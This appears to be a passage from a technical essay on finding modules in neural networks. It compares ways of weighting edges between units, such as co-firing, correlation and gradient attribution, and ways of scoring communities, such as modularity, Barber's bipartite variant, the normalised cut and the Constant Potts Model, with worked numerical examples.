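The features in the last row are independent: each fires on 90% of the blocks, and they fire together on 8,100, as chance predicts. Phi gives them no edge, but Jaccard gives them a much stronger edge than it gives the first pair, which fires together 50 times as often as chance predicts. Simple matching hardly distinguishes the first pair from the second, because two rare features are both inactive on almost every block.

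When Li and colleagues used phi to divide the features into two groups, one group was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures. Features in the same group also tended to have similar directions in activation space, and the groups made with phi matched the directions best. One score for this match was 954 standard deviations above its value for shuffled groups. This rules out chance but doesn't show how strong the match is, and features with similar directions probably respond to similar activations anyway.

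Two features count as firing together if they fire in the same 256-token block, even 200 tokens apart, so the edges mostly reflect which kinds of document both features appear in. We should therefore expect groups for code, chat and scientific papers, whether or not the model processes each with separate mechanisms.

Another measure of co-firing is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), the logarithm of how often two features fire together divided by how often they would by chance. For the first pair in the table, it is log 50, or about 3.9. If two features never fire together, it is minus infinity, which can't be an edge weight. *ISBC* (2026), which compresses representations of text into short codes of zeros and ones, uses PMI as the edge weight for the 43 pairs of code bits whose PMI is positive. The clustering ignores 77 pairs with a negative association, so it doesn't distinguish bits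 that tend to exclude each other from unrelated bits.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, look for features that fire together within a single prompt. In each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they keep the features that are among the five most active on at least one token. They join two features in adjacent layers if the Pearson correlation of their activations over the prompt's tokens is above 0.9, and drop features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text. The groups are the connected pieces that remain.

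A correlation of 0.9 is easy to reach in a short prompt. If two features each fire on only one token, their correlation is exactly 1 if it is the same token and slightly below 0 otherwise. An edge between two such features means only that the same token activated both. Some edges may also connect a feature to what is nearly a copy of itself in another layer, because the model's main pathway carries information from layer to layer.

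Even so, some of the groups had clear effects. When Deng and colleagues switched off a group for China and amplified one for Nigeria, the model answered a prompt about China's capital with "Abuja" instead of "Beijing". Swaps between countries succeeded 96% of the time on average, and swaps between verbs 48% of the time. But ablating most of the groups found by co-firing changed little, and the researchers chose which ones to use partly by how much effect ablating them had.

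### Acting together without interacting

All these edges can connect two units that share an input but don't affect each other. Suppose neuron S feeds neurons A and B, whose activations are always two and three times that of S. The correlation between A and B is 1, but removing A leaves B unchanged. In an ordinary MLP, neurons in the same layer receive nothing from each other, so a correlation between two of them must have another source.

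The shared cause can also lie in the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) notes that features often occur together because their concepts are correlated. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". If a model represents the name with a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, both fire on the name, but both also fire on a text that happens to mention a star and a cup of coffee. Counting how often they fire together can't distinguish these two cases.

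Co-firing graphs can also miss strong interactions. Like the TWERA filter, they leave out inhibition, though a signed correlation might show it as a negative edge.

One can compare joint activity with influence directly. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) first finds communities in signed correlation graphs of two language models, then combines them with the Jacobian *J* between earlier and later activations:

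$$K = C_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, J\, C_{\text{in}}$$

Each column of *C* represents one community, with the value $1/\sqrt{n}$ for each of its *n* members and 0 everywhere else. An entry of *K* therefore measures how strongly one earlier community, with all its members changing together, affects one later community. If both communities have four members and all 16 gradients between them are 0.5, the entry is 16 × 0.5/(2 × 2) = 2. If half the gradients are 0.5 and half are −0.5, the entry is 0, so an entry can be near zero even when individual units affect one another.

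Units that share an input may still form a module. Two neurons that never affect each other can do the same job, for instance by both raising the probability of the same word. Whether they do depends on how the network uses their outputs, which correlation and co-firing don't measure.

### What drives a unit and what it drives

We can also join two units if they have similar effects on the output, whatever makes them active. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls a measure *upstream* if it compares how units respond to inputs, and *downstream* if it compares how they affect the output. The paper tests whether the two kinds of measure give the same groups.

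Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits has two neurons that respond to a loop at the top of a digit. One raises the score for 8 and the other raises the score for 9, so they are similar upstream but not downstream. A third neuron responds to 4s with an open top, and a fourth responds to 4s with a closed top. These two are never active together, but both raise the score for 4, so they are similar downstream but not upstream.

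For upstream similarity, Lange and colleagues use either the absolute covariance of two neurons' activations (a correlation before dividing by the standard deviations), or a measure of whether the same small changes to the input affect both. One of their downstream measures compares the neurons' effects on the last layer:

$$S_{jk} = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_i J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ik}(x)\right|$$

Here $J_{ij}(x)$ is the gradient of output *i* with respect to neuron *j* on input *x*. If one loop neuron has gradients (3, 0) for the scores of 8 and 9, and the other has (0, 2), their similarity is 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. If both neurons for 4 have a gradient of 2 for the score of 4 and 0 for the other scores, their similarity is 2 × 2 = 4.

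Apart from the absolute value, this is the matrix *M* from the local interaction basis (LIB), with gradients to the last layer instead of the next one. Lange and colleagues use the entries between different features as edges. LIB rotates the coordinates to make those entries zero, and it also removes the covariances. A graph built from either the covariances or the entries of *M* would therefore have no edges within a layer of LIB features, as long as its downstream measure used the next layer.

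The other downstream measure is the second derivative of the network's error with respect to two neurons' activations, averaged over the inputs. It shows how much the effect of changing one neuron's activation depends on the other's. It captures some of the combined effects that attributions to single features leave out.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, varying the dropout and the penalties on the weights. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80%, which left 249. They used each of the four measures with and without rescaling, and searched every layer for the division with the highest modularity.

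The two upstream measures gave similar groups, and so did the two downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups. The authors had expected all the measures to give broadly similar groups. Rescaling the similarities made little difference on average.

Much of the agreement between the downstream measures also appeared in 500 untrained networks, so that part can't be evidence of learned modules. The agreement between upstream measures appeared only with training. The gap between the upstream and downstream groups existed before training, and training narrowed it slightly.

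The paper acknowledges that MNIST may have no meaningful modular solution. On a task with clearly separate parts, the two kinds of group might be more similar. Still, we can't assume that neurons with correlated activations have a common effect, so a measurement meant to find groups with a common effect should include the output.

In the same experiment, dropout raised modularity more than any penalty on the weights did, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. Modularity rose because groups of neurons became near-copies of one another, so if dropout switched off one copy, another could supply the same information. A cleanly separated community may therefore contain several neurons that act together because they do the same job.

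### Neurons that matter on the same prompts

A neuron can contribute to a prediction only if it is active and the prediction depends on it. Shilov and colleagues require both, and draw an edge between neurons that contribute to the same predictions unusually often. For a prompt *x*, they take the language model's most probable next token $\hat{y}$ and score every MLP neuron at the last position of the prompt:

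$$a_j(x) = \left|\,h_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y}\mid x)}{\partial h_j(x)}\right|$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1. A more active neuron, with an activation of 10 but a gradient of only 0.01, scores 0.1. Because of the absolute value, neurons that lower the prediction's probability count as much as those that raise it.

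They computed this score for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, on ten million prompts. In each of the 30 layers they used, they kept only the five highest-scoring neurons out of 14,336. This gives 150 neurons per prompt, which form 11,175 pairs. They built the graph from the number of prompts on which each pair occurs.

To check the score, they tested whether it could recover known neurons. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had used a different method to identify 28 neurons in one layer of the model that carry out addition, both in sums and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 for sums, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons picked at random would probably include none.

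Raw pair counts favour neurons that the score selects often, since these will often coincide even if they are unrelated. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert each count to a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies. Suppose each of two neurons is selected on 10,000 of the ten million prompts, or one in 1,000. If they were independent, both would be selected on about one prompt in a million, for an expected count of 10. If chance coincidences follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the standard deviation is the square root of 10, about 3.2. A count of 100 then has a z-score of (100 − 10)/3.2, or about 28.

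A z-score measures how surprising the count is, which is different from how closely the two neurons are related. The same calculation gives similar values for three very different pairs:

| Prompts selecting each neuron | Expected together | Observed together | Observed ÷ expected | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 1.1 | 32 |

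The first pair coincided only once, which is weak evidence of a pattern, and a minimum count can remove edges like this. The last pair coincided only 10% more often than chance predicts, but with so many observations, even an excess this small would be very unlikely if the units were independent. For the same reason, ten times as many prompts with the same proportions would make every z-score in the table about three times as large.

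Co-attribution edges can still link neurons that merely share a cause. The z-score's chance baseline accounts for how often each neuron matters, but not for what the prompts are about, so the neurons for French grammar and French place names in the earlier example could still get a high score. Shilov and colleagues expect that some of their communities are circuits whose neurons carry out successive steps, while in others the neurons repeatedly reinforce the same signal, but the edges don't distinguish the two cases.

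### How much the choice of score matters

To find out what the gradient adds, Shilov and colleagues repeated the search on one million prompts with eight scores. Each time, they selected the top five neurons per layer, built the graph, found communities, and counted how many of about 850,000 test prompts the first 10,000 communities covered. A prompt counts as covered if some community is both necessary and sufficient for the prediction within some of the model's layers.

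| How neurons are scored | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
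| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Control: communities with shuffled members | 2.91% |

The choice of gradient target makes little difference, but leaving the gradient out reduces coverage by almost three quarters. Multiplying the activation by the size of the neuron's output weights, which measures how much the neuron adds to the model's main pathway, hardly helps. The important factor seems to be whether the prediction depends on what the neuron adds.

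All three scores without gradients did slightly worse than the control. Shilov and colleagues made the control by taking the communities from the best score and swapping neurons between them within each layer, without changing any community's size. Those neurons had already been influential on some prompts, so the control had an advantage over neurons chosen only for being active. The 2.91% and 9.94% figures come from the same pool of neurons, so the gap between them is better evidence that the grouping itself matters.

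The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because the tests measure changes in the model's prediction, which is what gradients estimate. It also provides little evidence about correlations like those of Hod and colleagues, which use every neuron's activation on every input instead of only the top five in each layer. But choosing neurons by how active they are seems a poor way to start looking for groups that matter for a language model's next word.

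## The modularity score and its alternatives

*Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (Newman and Girvan, 2004) introduced modularity, the share of edge weight inside communities minus the share expected by chance. Without the subtraction, the score would be highest when every node belongs to one community. The score depends heavily on how chance is defined, and the usual definition suits neither layered networks nor correlations well.

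### Modularity term by term

For a division into communities, the score is

$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_{cc} - a_c^2\right)$$

Here $e_{cc}$ is the share of total edge weight on edges that join two nodes in community *c*, and $a_c$ is the share of edge ends, counted by weight, that belong to nodes in *c*. If we joined the ends at random, both ends of an edge would fall in *c* with probability $a_c^2$.

The same score can be written as a sum over pairs of nodes:

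$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between *i* and *j*, $k_i$ is the *strength* of node *i* (the total weight of its edges), and *m* is the total edge weight. The last factor is 1 if the two nodes are in the same community and 0 otherwise. *m* appears as 2*m* because the sum includes every pair in both orders and so counts each edge twice. The term $k_i k_j/2m$ is the expected weight between the two nodes under the *null model*, a random graph in which every node keeps its strength on average.

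The *resolution parameter* γ is 1 in the original definition. Lower values typically give fewer, larger communities, according to the manual for igraph, a software library for network analysis.

For example, take a graph with nodes 1 to 4 in one layer and nodes 5 to 8 in the next:

| | Node 5 | Node 6 | Node 7 | Node 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Node 2 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Node 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
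| Node 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6 form one block, and the other four nodes form another. The eight edges inside the blocks weigh 9 each and the eight edges across weigh 1 each, so the total weight is 80. Every node has a strength of 20. Each block has 36 units of weight inside it and 80 of the 160 units of strength, so

$$Q = 2\left(\frac{36}{80} - \left(\frac{80}{160}\right)^2\right) = 0.40$$

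A division into two communities can't score above 0.50, and this one would reach that limit if we removed the eight weak edges. The limit rises towards 1 as the number of communities grows. Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. One of their test graphs had 64 nodes in four equal groups, and each node had on average six edges inside its group and two to other groups. Its score peaked at around 0.5, which matches the expected value of 6/8 − 4 × (1/4)².

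Which partition scores highest depends on γ. The two blocks score 0.9 − 0.5γ, a single community scores 1 − γ, and four pairs (1 with 5, 2 with 6, and so on) score 0.45 − 0.25γ. Of the three, the blocks score highest when γ is between 0.2 and 1.8, the single community when γ is lower, and the pairs when it is higher. This graph has very clear blocks, and the range would be narrower for a graph with less clear ones.

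### Edges that cannot exist

The expected weight between any two nodes in this example is 20 × 20/160 = 2.5. This includes nodes 1 and 2, which no edge can join because they are in the same layer. Of the 80 units of weight in the null model, only 40 fall between the layers. The other 40 fall within a layer, some of them from a node to itself.

Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, points out that the usual score therefore always has a penalty for putting two nodes of the same layer in one community. ("Bipartite" means that the nodes fall into two sets and edges only run from one set to the other.) His null model has no weight within a layer. Between layers, the expected weight is $k_i d_j/m$, where $k_i$ is the strength of a node in the first layer and $d_j$ that of a node in the second. The score becomes

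$$Q_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i d_j}{m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

where *i* runs over the first layer and *j* over the second. In the example, the expected weight between layers doubles to 5. The eight edges inside blocks each exceed it by 4, so the blocks score 8 × 4/80 = 0.40, exactly as before.

To see why the scores agree, let $K_c$ be the total strength of a community's nodes in the first layer and $D_c$ the total in the second. The usual score subtracts $((K_c+D_c)/2m)^2$ for the community, and Barber's subtracts $K_c D_c/m^2$. The difference is

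$$\left(\frac{K_c+D_c}{2m}\right)^2 - \frac{K_c D_c}{m^2} = \left(\frac{K_c-D_c}{2m}\right)^2$$

A square is never negative, so Barber's score never subtracts more than the usual score. For each block in the example, $K_c$ and $D_c$ are both 40, so the difference is zero. For a community of nodes 1, 2, 3 and 5, $K_c$ and $D_c$ are 60 and 20, so the usual score subtracts 0.25 and Barber's subtracts 0.1875.

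An edge inside a community adds the same amount to $K_c$ and $D_c$, so the two can differ only if the edges leaving the community from one layer have more total weight than those leaving from the other. The choice of null model therefore hardly matters in a two-layer graph with cleanly separated communities.

It matters much more in deep networks. If we extend the example to eight layers of four nodes, with the same table of weights between each layer and the next, two blocks running through all eight layers still score 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If we then cut each block in half between the fourth and fifth layers, one of the seven sets of edges no longer counts as internal, so the internal share falls from 0.90 to 0.77. But the expected share falls from 0.50 to 0.25, because each of the four communities now has a quarter of the edge ends. The score rises to 0.52, although the weights between the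 fourth and fifth layers are the same as between any other adjacent layers. This happens because the usual null model assigns a large expected share to impossible edges, such as those from the first layer to the eighth, and the cut removes that share from the sum.

Even if all the edges were equal, so that there were no blocks, cutting the eight layers in half would give a modularity score of 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. This is within the range Newman and Girvan give for networks with real communities.

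One remedy is to apply Barber's null model separately to each pair of adjacent layers. The uncut blocks then score 0.40, the cut ones score 0.34, and the featureless network cut in half scores 0. Making the edges directed is not enough. igraph's formula for directed graphs uses the weight going out of *i* and the weight coming into *j*, which amounts to Barber's formula when there are two layers. With eight layers, it still assigns expected weight between layers that are not adjacent, and the featureless network cut in half scores 0.37.

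In a three- or four-layer version of the example, cutting the blocks by depth lowers the usual score. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs of their small models have three and four layers, so the problem may not affect them. Their graph of GPT-2 small has six sets of edges for each of its 12 transformer blocks, so the usual score would strongly favour cuts by depth.

Another way to avoid impossible edges is to look at one layer at a time and join two of its nodes if they have neighbours in common. Barber warns that this loses information, and cites work showing that it can give wrong groups when the new edges carry no weights. His own score also limits the number of communities to at most the number of nodes in the smaller layer. *Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard* (2013) proves that maximising his score, like maximising the usual one, is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method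 that always finds the best division.

### The formula in the LIB paper

Bushnaq and colleagues were looking for groups of LIB features with low *node-connectivity* to the rest of the network, meaning that removing only a few nodes would disconnect them. They had no efficient way to compute this, so they used modularity as an approximation. The two measures can give different results. If a single feature has ten edges to another module, removing that feature removes all ten, but each of those edges lowers the modularity score of the division.

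With simpler indices, the score in their paper is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{l}\;\sum_{i \in L_{l+1}}\;\sum_{j \in L_l}\delta(c_i, c_j)\left(\mathcal{E}_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)$$

where $L_l$ is the set of features in layer *l* and $\mathcal{E}$ is the rescaled edge weight. It looks like the standard formula, but the sum includes only pairs in adjacent layers, as Barber's does, and takes each pair once. Both denominators are still 2*m*, which is correct only if the sum takes every pair in both orders and includes pairs within a layer.

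Suppose we apply this formula, as printed, to the two-layer example and take each node's strength to be 20. If all nodes form one community, the edge weights sum to 80 and the expected weights sum to 16 × 400/160 = 40, so Q = (80 − 40)/160 = 0.25. A single community should score 0, since it doesn't divide the nodes.

| Division of the two-layer graph | Usual modularity | Barber's modularity | LIB formula as printed |
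|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes together | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two blocks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Four linked pairs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1625 |
| One community per layer | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

On two layers, the printed formula equals half of Barber's score with γ set to 0.5, so it favours larger communities. The two blocks still score highest here. But if the edges inside blocks weighed 7 and those across blocks weighed 3, the formula would give the two blocks 0.225 and the single community 0.25, so it would favour leaving the graph undivided. Barber's score would favour the two blocks, giving them 0.20 and the single community 0.

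This may only be a notation error. The authors searched for communities with the Leiden algorithm, and ordinary software for it computes the standard modularity. The printed formula also lacks the resolution parameter they report, which was 1 by default and 0.5 for one graph. Their code library, *rib (LIB)*, doesn't show which formula they used, because its README lists scripts for training networks, building graphs and running ablations but none for clustering. The printed formula alone therefore doesn't show that their communities are wrong.

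### Chance in a correlation matrix

Graphs of correlated activations have no impossible edges, since any two neurons can be correlated, but their edges depend on one another. If neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Random graphs don't have this constraint, so compared with them, three neurons that are all correlated with one another look more surprising than they are.

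Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Introduction to correlation networks* that the null model should itself be a random correlation matrix. Filling a table with numbers drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1 will almost never produce one unless the table is small, because the numbers must satisfy all the constraints on a correlation matrix at once.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2015), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, build a null model from random matrix theory, which describes what a correlation matrix looks like when nothing is really correlated. Even unrelated neurons have small correlations in a finite sample. Together these produce spurious patterns of neurons that seem to vary together. The patterns are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the eigenvalue of each measures how much variation it accounts for. With unlimited data, unrelated neurons would give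 eigenvalues of exactly 1. With *N* neurons and *n* inputs, the largest eigenvalue is instead about

$$\xi_+ = \left(1+\sqrt{N/n}\right)^2$$

For 100 neurons and 400 inputs, the limit is 2.25, so any pattern with a smaller eigenvalue could be noise. With only 100 inputs, the limit would be 4, so short texts make it much harder to distinguish real groups from accidental ones.

The method splits the correlation matrix *C* into three parts:

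$$C = C^{(r)} + C^{(g)} + C^{(m)}$$

The first part, $C^{(r)}$, contains the patterns that could be noise. The last, $C^{(m)}$, contains the single strongest pattern, called the *market mode* because the method was first used on share prices, which tend to rise and fall together. In an image classifier, the market mode might be the overall brightness of the image, which could affect nearly every neuron without making them a module. The middle part contains everything else, and is where one looks for groups. To use this split in modularity, one replaces $k_i k_j/2m$ with either $C^{(r)}$ alone or $C^{(r)} + C^{(m)}$.

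Whether to remove the market mode is a matter of judgement. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) applied the method to correlations between dengue fever case counts in different places. It could not identify anything corresponding to a market mode in these data, so it removed only the noise.

The choice of null model can change the result completely. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) compared several null models, and with one from MacMahon and Garlaschelli, none of five real correlation matrices had significant communities. The paper also tested null models on matrices built to have no structure beyond each node's total correlation. The H-Q-S null model still led to significant communities for every dataset, so the paper rejected it. Anyone who looks for communities in correlated neurons could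 run the same check.

One can also set a chance level for each edge separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) does this for a weight graph, where an edge measures how well the directions one component writes to match those another reads from. If the directions were random, the square of this measure would average exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the model's main pathway. For GPT-2 small, that average is 1/768. This baseline shows which edges are stronger than chance, but it can't replace the null model in modularity, because if every edge were equally far above chance, there would still be no communities.

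### The normalised cut

The clusters that Hod and colleagues found come from *spectral clustering*, which doesn't use modularity at all. It looks for a division with a low *normalised cut*:

$$\text{Ncut} = \sum_c \frac{\text{cut}(c)}{\text{vol}(c)}$$

Here cut(*c*) is the total weight of the edges that leave community *c*, and vol(*c*) is the total strength of its nodes. Each term is the share of the community's strength that comes from edges to nodes outside it. In the two-layer example, these edges account for 8 of each block's 80 units of strength, so the normalised cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

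Without the division by vol(*c*), the smallest cut would often separate a single weakly connected node from everything else. If a node's only edge has weight 1, separating that node gives a cut of just 1. But that edge accounts for all of the node's strength, so the node's term in the normalised cut is 1, the largest possible.

Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large graphs. Spectral clustering approximates it by computing a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, using them as coordinates for the nodes, and grouping nodes that lie close together.

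The normalised cut can't determine how many communities there should be. A single community containing the whole network has no edges leaving it and scores 0, the best possible score, and merging two communities never makes the score worse. Hod and colleagues therefore chose the number in advance, using 32 clusters for networks trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and 16 for smaller networks. Finding 16 clusters is therefore no evidence that a network has 16 parts. They repeated some of the experiments on smaller networks with 8 and 12 clusters and got similar results.

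When there are only two communities, we can compare the normalised cut with modularity directly. Let *x* be the share of all strength in the first community and *b* the weight crossing the border divided by 2*m*. Then

$$Q = 2\left[x(1-x) - b\right] \qquad\qquad \text{Ncut} = \frac{b}{x(1-x)}$$

Both compare the crossing weight with *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when the two communities are equal. Modularity takes the difference and the normalised cut takes the ratio, so they can prefer different divisions. Suppose we can split a graph with 1,000 units of strength in two ways:

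| Strength of the two communities | Weight crossing | Modularity (higher is better) | Normalised cut (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100 and 900 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Modularity favours the even split, although more weight crosses it. The normalised cut favours separating the small group, whose outside connections account for only 5% of its strength. The normalised cut is the better of the two for finding a small, self-contained mechanism in a large network, provided we ask for a suitable number of clusters.

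The normalised cut has no null model, so it has no penalty for impossible edges. It can still favour cuts by depth, because a cut between two layers crosses only one set of edges. In the eight-layer example, separating the two blocks gives 0.20 and cutting the network in half by depth gives 0.29, so separating the blocks has the better (lower) score. If the edges weighed 7 and 3 instead of 9 and 1, separating the blocks would give 0.60, and the cut by depth would score better. Hod and colleagues clustered whole networks, but they also clustered each layer with only its neighbours, which leaves far fewer ways to cut by depth.

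### The Constant Potts Model

The *Constant Potts Model* (CPM) replaces the expected weight with one fixed number for every pair of nodes. leidenalg's *Reference*, the manual for a Leiden software package, lists it alongside modularity as a score that users can choose. For communities with $w_c$ units of internal weight and $n_c$ nodes, the score is

$$H = \sum_c\left(w_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right)$$

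The fraction is the number of node pairs in the community. A community adds to the score only if its average internal edge weight, counting missing edges as zero, is above γ. Merging two communities raises the score only if the average weight between them is above γ. So this γ is a threshold in the same units as the edge weights, whereas the γ in modularity multiplies an expected weight.

In the two-layer example, each block has six pairs with a total weight of 36, an average of 6 per pair. Between the blocks there are 16 pairs with a total weight of 8, an average of 0.5. If γ is below 0.5, the best division is a single community. If γ is between 0.5 and 4.5, the best division is the two blocks, and above 4.5 the blocks break into linked pairs.

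These limits are exactly 2.5 times the limits for modularity, which are 0.2 and 1.8. Every node has a strength of 20, so modularity also subtracts the same amount, 2.5γ, from every pair. The two scores can disagree about a division only when nodes have different strengths.

In real interaction graphs, node strengths differ, often by a lot. Suppose 2*m* is 10,000 and an edge of weight 9 joins two hubs with a strength of 1,000 each. The expected weight between the hubs is 100, far more than 9, so modularity favours separating them. With γ = 5, the CPM favours joining them because 9 is greater than γ. Suppose another edge, of weight 1, joins two rare features with a strength of 2 each. The expected weight is 0.0004, so modularity strongly favours joining them, relative to their size, while the CPM favours keeping them apart because 1 is less than γ.

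Whether modularity or a fixed threshold works better depends on what the edge weights mean. In a graph of average attributions, a feature that fires rarely may have weak edges to everything, even if it always interacts with the same features. A fixed threshold would isolate it. Modularity can group it with those features, but it may also join two features that hardly do anything. If the weights already adjust for how often each node is active, as phi coefficients and z-scores do, then subtracting an expected weight based on node strength partly repeats that correction, and a fixed threshold makes more sense.

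The CPM's score for a group also doesn't depend on the rest of the graph. If we add a second, unconnected copy of the two-layer example, the expected weight in modularity falls from 2.5 to 1.25 for every pair in the original, because 2*m* has doubled. In the CPM, nothing changes for the original nodes. Modularity's dependence on the size of the whole graph causes its resolution limit, the tendency to merge small communities in large graphs. However, the CPM requires us to choose γ in the right units. Multiplying every edge weight by ten leaves modularity unchanged, but the CPM then needs a γ ten times larger to give the same communities.

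The CPM doesn't solve the problem of impossible edges, since it counts pairs within a layer and pairs in distant layers. A block with two nodes in each of eight layers has 120 pairs, of which only 28 can have an edge. If those edges all weigh 9, the average weight per pair is 2.1, compared with 6 for the two-layer block, although the connections are just as strong. A high enough γ would split the block by depth. Counting only pairs in adjacent layers makes the average 9 for both blocks.

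## Thresholding and rescaling the edges

Almost no edge in a measured interaction graph is exactly zero. Most are tiny, but there are so many of them that together they can outweigh the strong ones. Suppose two adjacent layers have 50 features each, and the features form two groups, with 25 features from each layer in each group. Every feature in the first layer has edges of weight 1 to two features of its own group in the next layer, and edges of weight 0.05 to the other 48. The 100 strong edges have a total weight of 100, and the 2,400 weak ones have a total weight of 120. The two groups get a modularity score of only 0.22. Deleting every edge below 0.1 raises the score to 0.50, the maximum for two groups.

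Deleting weak edges can also remove real interactions, since 20 edges of 0.05 into one feature may together contribute as much as a single edge of 1. The cutoff affects both which groups are found and how well they score. In Deng and colleagues' study of co-firing features, the groups are the connected components that remain after dropping every correlation of 0.9 or less, so a slightly lower cutoff could add an edge that merges two groups.

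### Removing edges until performance drops

Bushnaq and colleagues set the cutoff for their LIB graphs by ablating edges and measuring how much worse the network became. For example, suppose features *u* and *v* have activations of 1 and 2, and the next layer has two features, *p* = 3*u* + 4*v* and *r* = 5*u* + *v*. With nothing removed, *p* is 11 and *r* is 7. To ablate the edge from *u* to *p*:

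1. Set *u* to zero and compute the next layer, which gives *p* = 8 and *r* = 2. Keep only *p*.
2. Restore *u* and compute the layer again, which gives *p* = 11 and *r* = 7. Keep only *r*.
3. Put the two together, so that *p* = 8 and *r* = 7, and run the rest of the network from there.

Ablating the whole feature *u* would have given *p* = 8 and *r* = 2. LIB subtracts the mean from each layer's activations, so setting a LIB feature to zero sets it to its average over the dataset, which is usually a milder change than switching off a neuron.

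The same procedure can remove thousands of edges at once. Each target then has its own list of sources to set to zero, and targets with different lists need separate runs of the layer. With 768 targets, this can take 768 runs for each input.

To find out how many edges a layer needs, Bushnaq and colleagues sort them by size and remove as many of the smallest as they can while keeping performance above a set level. They find the stopping point by bisection, for example by first keeping only the largest half of the edges. If the network still performs well enough, they try the largest quarter, and if it doesn't, they try the largest three quarters. Each test halves the remaining range, so 20 tests are enough for the 589,824 possible edges between two sets of 768 features. In practice the search took 10 to 20 tests.

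The required level of performance differed between models. A small transformer trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113) had to stay above 99.9% accuracy. An image classifier had to stay within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy. For language models, the average loss could rise by up to 0.1, which means the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a relatively large increase and say the choice of 0.1 is arbitrary. They used it to compare LIB with principal components, and any reasonable level might do for that comparison. They didn't claim that the deleted edges were unimportant.

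An average over the dataset can also hide the loss of a rare mechanism. The modular addition transformer had about 8,900 test sums, so it could get eight of them wrong and still pass. If it used some edges only for those eight sums, the search could delete all of those edges. Averaging by root mean square gives rare, strong interactions more weight, but this helps only if their edges rank high enough to be kept.

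The method assumes that an edge's size is a good guide to its importance. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that if it isn't, the search may delete an important edge and keep less important ones. For example, suppose two edges into a feature contribute 5.1 and −5.0 whenever they are active. Removing both would change the feature's input by only 0.1. But the search removes the smaller one first, which changes the input by 5, so it may keep both. LIB removes correlations within a layer, which should make such cancellations less common than they are between raw neurons.

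Cancellation is also a problem for the bisection, which assumes that keeping more edges never makes performance worse. The number it finds is therefore the fewest edges needed only if we remove them in order of size, and a different order might need fewer. Instead of relying on size, one could test edges by removing them individually. ACDC, a 2023 method that Shilov and colleagues cite, does this for one chosen behaviour. But with half a million edges between two layers, this takes far more than 20 tests.

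### Why take logarithms

Bushnaq and colleagues don't use the surviving edges as they are. They give the community-detection algorithm the weights

$$\mathcal{E}_{ij} = \log\frac{E_{ij}}{e}$$

where $E_{ij}$ is the measured edge and *e* is the smallest edge that the network needed in the ablation test. Any edge below *e* would get a negative weight, so the formula makes sense only once those edges are gone.

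The logarithm comes from the argument that training favours modular networks because they leave more freedom to change the weights. In their theory of the method, Bushnaq and colleagues work out how much of this freedom a link between two modules takes away. They count a changed network as the same as the original if the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs is below a cutoff ε. The freedom is then the volume of weight settings that stay below the cutoff.

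Suppose module 1 contains a node *v*, and module 2 reads it through a weight *w*. Some changes to the weights inside module 1 leave its own output alone but shift *v* by an amount Δ*v*. The shift changes what module 2 computes by about *w*Δ*v*, which adds about $w^2\Delta v^2$ to the squared difference. To stay below the cutoff, we need

$$|\Delta v| < \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{w}$$

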